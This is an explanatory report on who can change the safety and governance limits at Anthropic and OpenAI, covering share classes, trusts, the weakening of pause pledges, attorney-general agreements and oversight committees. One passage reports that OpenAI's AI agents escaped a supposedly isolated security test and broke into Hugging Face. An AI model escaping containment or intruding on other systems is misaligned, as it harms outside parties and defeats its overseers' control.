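The details became public when a member of the online forum LessWrong obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. The resulting post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, describes a "Transfer Approval Threshold" for changes to the trust's position. This threshold rose to 85 per cent of the voting power. Amending the charter to change the trust also required the approval of three quarters of the directors.

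These numbers made the failsafe hard to use. Just before the stock market listing, each of Anthropic's seven founders held between 3.6 and 3.7 per cent of the voting stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any five of them had more than the 15 per cent needed to keep the other stockholders from reaching 85 per cent. Three quarters of a five-member board meant four directors, so at least two of the three whom the trust could elect had to agree. The trustees could have replaced directors who seemed likely to agree.

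Anthropic's lawyers also tried to avoid the flaw that the faction exploited on the council of ninety, where one clause was easier to change than another. Morley and colleagues say the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company all used the same amendment procedures. But the rule about three quarters of the directors concerned the charter. If stockholders could amend the trust agreement without the board, they could have changed how trustees are chosen without touching the Class T stock.

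The 85 per cent threshold comes from the charter Anthropic had as a private company. Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, with a different distribution of votes, so the old figure may not reflect what removing the trust would take today.

### The founders' share

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each and expected trading to begin on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The first confidential draft of its listing documents did not include a special share for the founders (The Legal 500, *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7*, 2026), but a later draft added one. In September the company was asking its existing stockholders to approve the change (CNA, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*).

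Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
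| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so four can normally decide. If there is no majority, its votes generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A stock, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore cannot control the share even with the support of his sister Daniela, the company's president.

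The founders' ordinary shares give each of them another 1.6 per cent of the vote. If all seven vote together, they have about 61 per cent, enough to win an ordinary vote even if every outside investor opposes them.

### Three directors or four?

The board now has seven seats. Some accounts say the trust chooses three directors and others say four, because one seat requires an extra approval. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, cites the final prospectus for the trust's right to elect four, subject to that approval for one of them. According to Boston 25 News, the trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders were expected to control.

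The trustees can therefore fill three seats as they like. The founders control the general vote, which fills another three. For a majority, the trustees need a fourth director whom the nominating committee will accept. Stock exchange rules usually require members of such a committee to be independent of management, but they exempt companies with a controlling stockholder. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

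The founders can't choose the seventh director by themselves either, so the two sides may have to settle on someone both trust. But failing to agree would hurt the trustees more. If the seat were empty and the other six directors split three to three, the board could not dismiss the chief executive, and the trustees have no power to dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The deadlock would also stop the founders from getting new decisions through the board, but they would already hold the top jobs.

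The difficulty continues after the seventh director takes office. Directors have a reason to listen to whoever can remove them. The trustees can remove three directors at will but would need the committee's agreement to remove the fourth, so Gadinis doubts that they could always replace a majority of the board.

### Who could overrule the trustees now?

The founders' 50.1 per cent applies to matters that go to stockholders generally. According to Libnanews, the trust's Class T rights have their own amendment conditions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. The employees' votes come from the Class E stock, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely by how many of their own shares they have pledged to charity.

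If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's protection against the founders depends on Anthropic's staff. Employees who have given away much of their stock have less to gain from removing a body that might put safety before profit. They also know the company's work far better than outside investors. But the founders run the company that employs them, and staff may trust the founders' judgement more than that of trustees they rarely meet. Founders and staff could also change their minds for the same reason, such as a belief that the trustees were holding Anthropic back when a rival seemed about to overtake it.

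The founders' power has no expiry date, but it ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row and a further period of 450 days then runs out. At that point the company takes back the Class F share without payment, and the Class E stock disappears with it. Ordinary stockholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not, and the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs more than one election to replace most of the directors.

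Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, but only well after the company thinks AI will have transformed the world. In the 2023 plan, the trust was to become harder to override as the technology became more dangerous. Under the new structure, it may not reach full strength until after the decisions Anthropic created it to influence have been made.

KSL reports that Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock ending or passing to somebody who doesn't share its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But the new holder could choose directors who read those provisions differently, and "the long-term benefit of humanity" can be read in many ways.

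### A pledge the board could drop

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was much less protected than the trust. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause training any model that was about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these rules substantially only in an extreme emergency.

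A majority of Anthropic's directors could change its Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without the trustees' consent or a stockholder vote. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would now hold back on its own only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models.

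Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, said it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become more dangerous. In 2023 it had hoped its promise would encourage rivals to make similar ones and governments to make them law, but too little of that had happened.

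This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company may do little except remove it from the race. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause is hardest to keep when rivals carry on, so Anthropic released itself from the promise in the situation where outsiders most needed it. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised a different objection. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

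When the board dropped the pledge, the trust's appointees were still seven weeks away from becoming a majority. A board with that majority might well have made the same decision. The company's position has not changed since, judging by Mowshowitz's reading of the listing documents. He says Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

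The weak amendment rule had some advantages. The directors could correct a policy they thought had become harmful, and a later board could restore the pledge just as easily. If the pledge had been in the charter, protected by an 85 per cent threshold, Anthropic might have had to stop training while less cautious companies continued. Or it might have reinterpreted the pledge, for instance by deciding that weaker safeguards were adequate.

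### Is the trust powerless?

The LessWrong author had earlier suggested that the trust might be powerless, because stockholders could override it on terms the company had not published. The charter did not settle the matter, and the author said that the concerns "all still stand in some form", taking only slight comfort from finding nothing worse. The listing documents later disclosed much more of the structure. They show that the trust is better at protecting Anthropic's leaders from investors than at protecting anyone from those leaders.

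The trust and the founders' share of the vote are together a strong defence against investors. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, but their Class N stock has no general vote. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of Class N stock when Anthropic went public. Shares sold to an unrelated buyer generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but the founders still have 50.1 per cent of the vote. A buyer like Musk could not take over Anthropic by offering stockholders a high price unless the founders or the directors agreed.

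The founders' supporters can argue that the founders' control is the most important protection. The seven left OpenAI together in 2020, partly over safety, and have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If they are, then giving them control protects the mission, and the trustees provide a useful second opinion. But a limit on power is meant to work even if the people who hold it turn out to be less trustworthy than they seemed, or change their minds.

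The trustees' interests and knowledge also matter. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for ensuring good corporate governance rather than preventing AI disasters. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. The trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, but the company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees might therefore have to rely on the company's managers to learn that something was wrong.

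The trust may still have influence that outsiders can't see. Its three freely chosen directors attend the board's discussions about whether to release a model, and they can question the founders and demand evidence. Anthropic must also disclose more to the public now that it is a listed company, and Gadinis thinks investors' questions could restrain it as much as its unusual structure does.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the same reporters that the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. Doing so could be very expensive, because Anthropic has contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, that Zinner puts at roughly $900 billion over many years, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The listing brought in about $117 billion, so the company could survive a short pause in training. But if the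 trustees secured a fourth director and the board voted for a longer pause, the company would still have to pay for most of the computers it had stopped using.

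## Who can undo the limits built into OpenAI?

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The board's power over the chief executive was one of several limits that OpenAI set on itself in its early years. OpenAI has since dropped or weakened others, with the approval of the board that was supposed to uphold them.

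### A charity with capped investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no stockholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Its certificate of incorporation now gives its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity" and rules out "the private gain of any person", as quoted in *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's 2025 appeal against the company's restructuring. The directors could amend the certificate, but they held the charity's assets for the public. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

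By 2019 OpenAI needed far more money for computing than donors would give, so the board created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI.

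The nonprofit's board could change these terms by agreement with the investors. A cap of 100 times their investment matters to investors only if the company becomes enormously valuable, and by then they have more money at stake and more influence over whether the cap stays.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, which he chaired, and he then resigned. Brockman had not known about the meeting beforehand, according to Fortune (2023).

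The directors had the legal authority to do this. Investors had no vote, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explains that Delaware holds nonprofit directors to much the same duties as other directors, who must inform themselves and put the corporation's interests before their own. But OpenAI's structure was meant to keep financial motives out of such decisions, so investors would have struggled to show that the directors owed them any duty.

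The board had been poorly informed for some time. Helen Toner, one of the four, later testified that it learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. Microsoft offered jobs to him, to Brockman and to any staff who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

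In Weingast's model, a ruler falls when enough people refuse to cooperate with him. At OpenAI, the staff's refusal protected Altman, the chief executive, from the board that was meant to restrain him. The directors had given little explanation for dismissing him, so employees had no clear breach to rally against. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that a later review found the dismissal was prompted by a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The staff might have behaved differently if the board had dismissed Altman for insisting on releasing a dangerous model.

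They would also have had less leverage if AI systems had been doing most of OpenAI's work. Whether that would have helped the board or Altman depends on which of them the systems obeyed.

### The plan to give up control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic uses. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would lose control of it and instead fund charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit's own board, which Altman had rejoined in March 2024, had the power to approve this, and investors gave it reasons to do so. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its planned 2025 investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

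Two state attorneys general provided the outside check. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024 after hearing of the plan. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that operate or hold assets there, wherever they are incorporated. Either could have asked a court to block the change. In April 2025 the open letter argued that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the charity's beneficiaries, and a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to act. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on serious misconceptions about OpenAI's charitable focus.

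On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

The directors may have had a reason of their own. In February Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a rival, had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. That month Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board new powers to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that if most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal to the company, the power to choose the company's directors mainly protects them from its largest stockholders.

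### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three arrangements.

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company's directors must put first | The mission | At most, a balance between the mission and stockholders' interests | The mission alone on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
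| Who controls the company | The nonprofit | Stockholders | The Foundation, by choosing the directors |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | Only through its other powers |

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

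OpenAI argues in *Our structure* that it needed ordinary shares to raise capital and attract staff, and that a richer Foundation can do more good. It calls the result the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry today". The argument about money has some force, because a charity that cannot pay for computing has little influence over how others build AGI, and the profits that came with the 2 per cent stake might never have exceeded the caps.

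The critics reply that the caps were meant for the case in which AGI makes a few investors extraordinarily rich, and that OpenAI removed them as that case became easier to imagine. They also object to the Foundation's right to receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, because the Foundation is in charge of safety and this gives it a reason to favour speed. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

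### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Neither attorney general went to court, and their conditions overlap heavily.

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it may remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its business, or, generally, create a new class of stock that votes for directors.

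On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk rules would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but not sit on its board.

The Foundation must notify California at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The 21 days begin only when the notice includes all the material facts. The state may hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

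The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing. But its most important power, the Foundation's control of the company, is easier to remove. The Foundation has that control only while it holds a special class of stock called Class N, which the memorandum allows its board to give up. California would get time to investigate and sue, but it could not veto the decision. To block it, the state would have to persuade a judge that the directors had breached the agreement or their duty to the charity.

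An attorney general is also an elected politician, and a successor could agree to end the memorandum. California has reasons to accommodate OpenAI. The memorandum begins with praise for the company's jobs and tax revenue, and in it OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in the state. But Bonta and Jennings had already made OpenAI abandon a plan that its board supported, which no other outside body had managed.

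### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's veto over the company is weaker because nearly the same people run both. The agreements gave the Foundation one year to find a second director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee. That left nine of its eleven directors on both boards, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance, but it also means that a change requiring both boards' consent is decided mostly by the same nine people.

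Stockholders cannot appoint directors, but by a two-thirds vote they can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation holds 26 per cent of the shares, so the other stockholders would need about 90 per cent of their own shares to reach two thirds without it. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 20 per cent, they would need about 83 per cent, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

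OpenAI also made its chief executive harder to dismiss. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites an expert witness's analysis of trial documents. The company's board appears to have eight non-employee directors, so dismissal would take six votes and any three could block it. The new rule would not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted for it.

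This protection has the same gap as the council of ninety's sixty-vote threshold. Suppose five of the eight want to dismiss Altman, one fewer than needed. If Kolter and Christiano agree, the group has seven of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. Assuming that board acts by simple majority, they could replace the three who object and then dismiss him. Here the easier route would help the people meant to restrain the chief executive, but they would still need staff and investors to accept the result.

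### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI's nonprofit about $38 million, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 and later added Microsoft. He accused them of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury found that any harm to him came before the cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

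The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a founding promise. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that there was no binding agreement to remain a pure nonprofit, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports. Musk was also an awkward person to enforce one. In 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI himself, either through a for-profit company or by folding it into Tesla. He said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. (His company xAI has a case before that court, but it concerns trade secrets.)

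The outcome shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a promise that an organisation abandons in stages. After the first small change, the donor may have no serious harm to point to, and by the time the pattern is obvious, the deadline for suing may have passed. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and they kept their right to sue.

### A year under the new rules

Kolter testified at Musk's trial that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is better evidence that the committee has real control than Weissman had in 2025, though OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why.

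The committee's role in a more serious case is unknown. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The group could not establish whether anyone told the committee. The committee has authority over both the development and release of OpenAI's models, so it could probably have stepped in. But its members are part-time directors, and the Foundation has no publicly known staff to help them monitor the company. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

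The committee's powers also depend on what counts as a "safety and security" decision. OpenAI has not published its definition, or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. A narrow reading of that phrase could weaken the limit without any amendment or notice to California.

Other safety rules are easier to change. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it judges whether a model is safe, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on release unless the committee intervenes. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level of risk. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then classed a model called Astra as critical for cyberattacks without having made the update, though it had announced in August that one was coming. Anthropic's pledge to pause also did not hold when the situation it was written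 for arrived.

In its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI makes a more drastic promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, like-minded project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general had the company adopt the charter as its guide to the mission. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to legally bind the company.

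### Going public

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents to regulators in June 2026 but did not set a date for going public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman has since suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing. The memorandum doesn't require the Foundation to give up either. If new investors wanted to elect directors, the company would need the Foundation's written approval, and California would get its 21 days' notice. The Foundation's board could refuse, but most of its members would also be directors of the company trying to sell the shares, and the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI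 shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).
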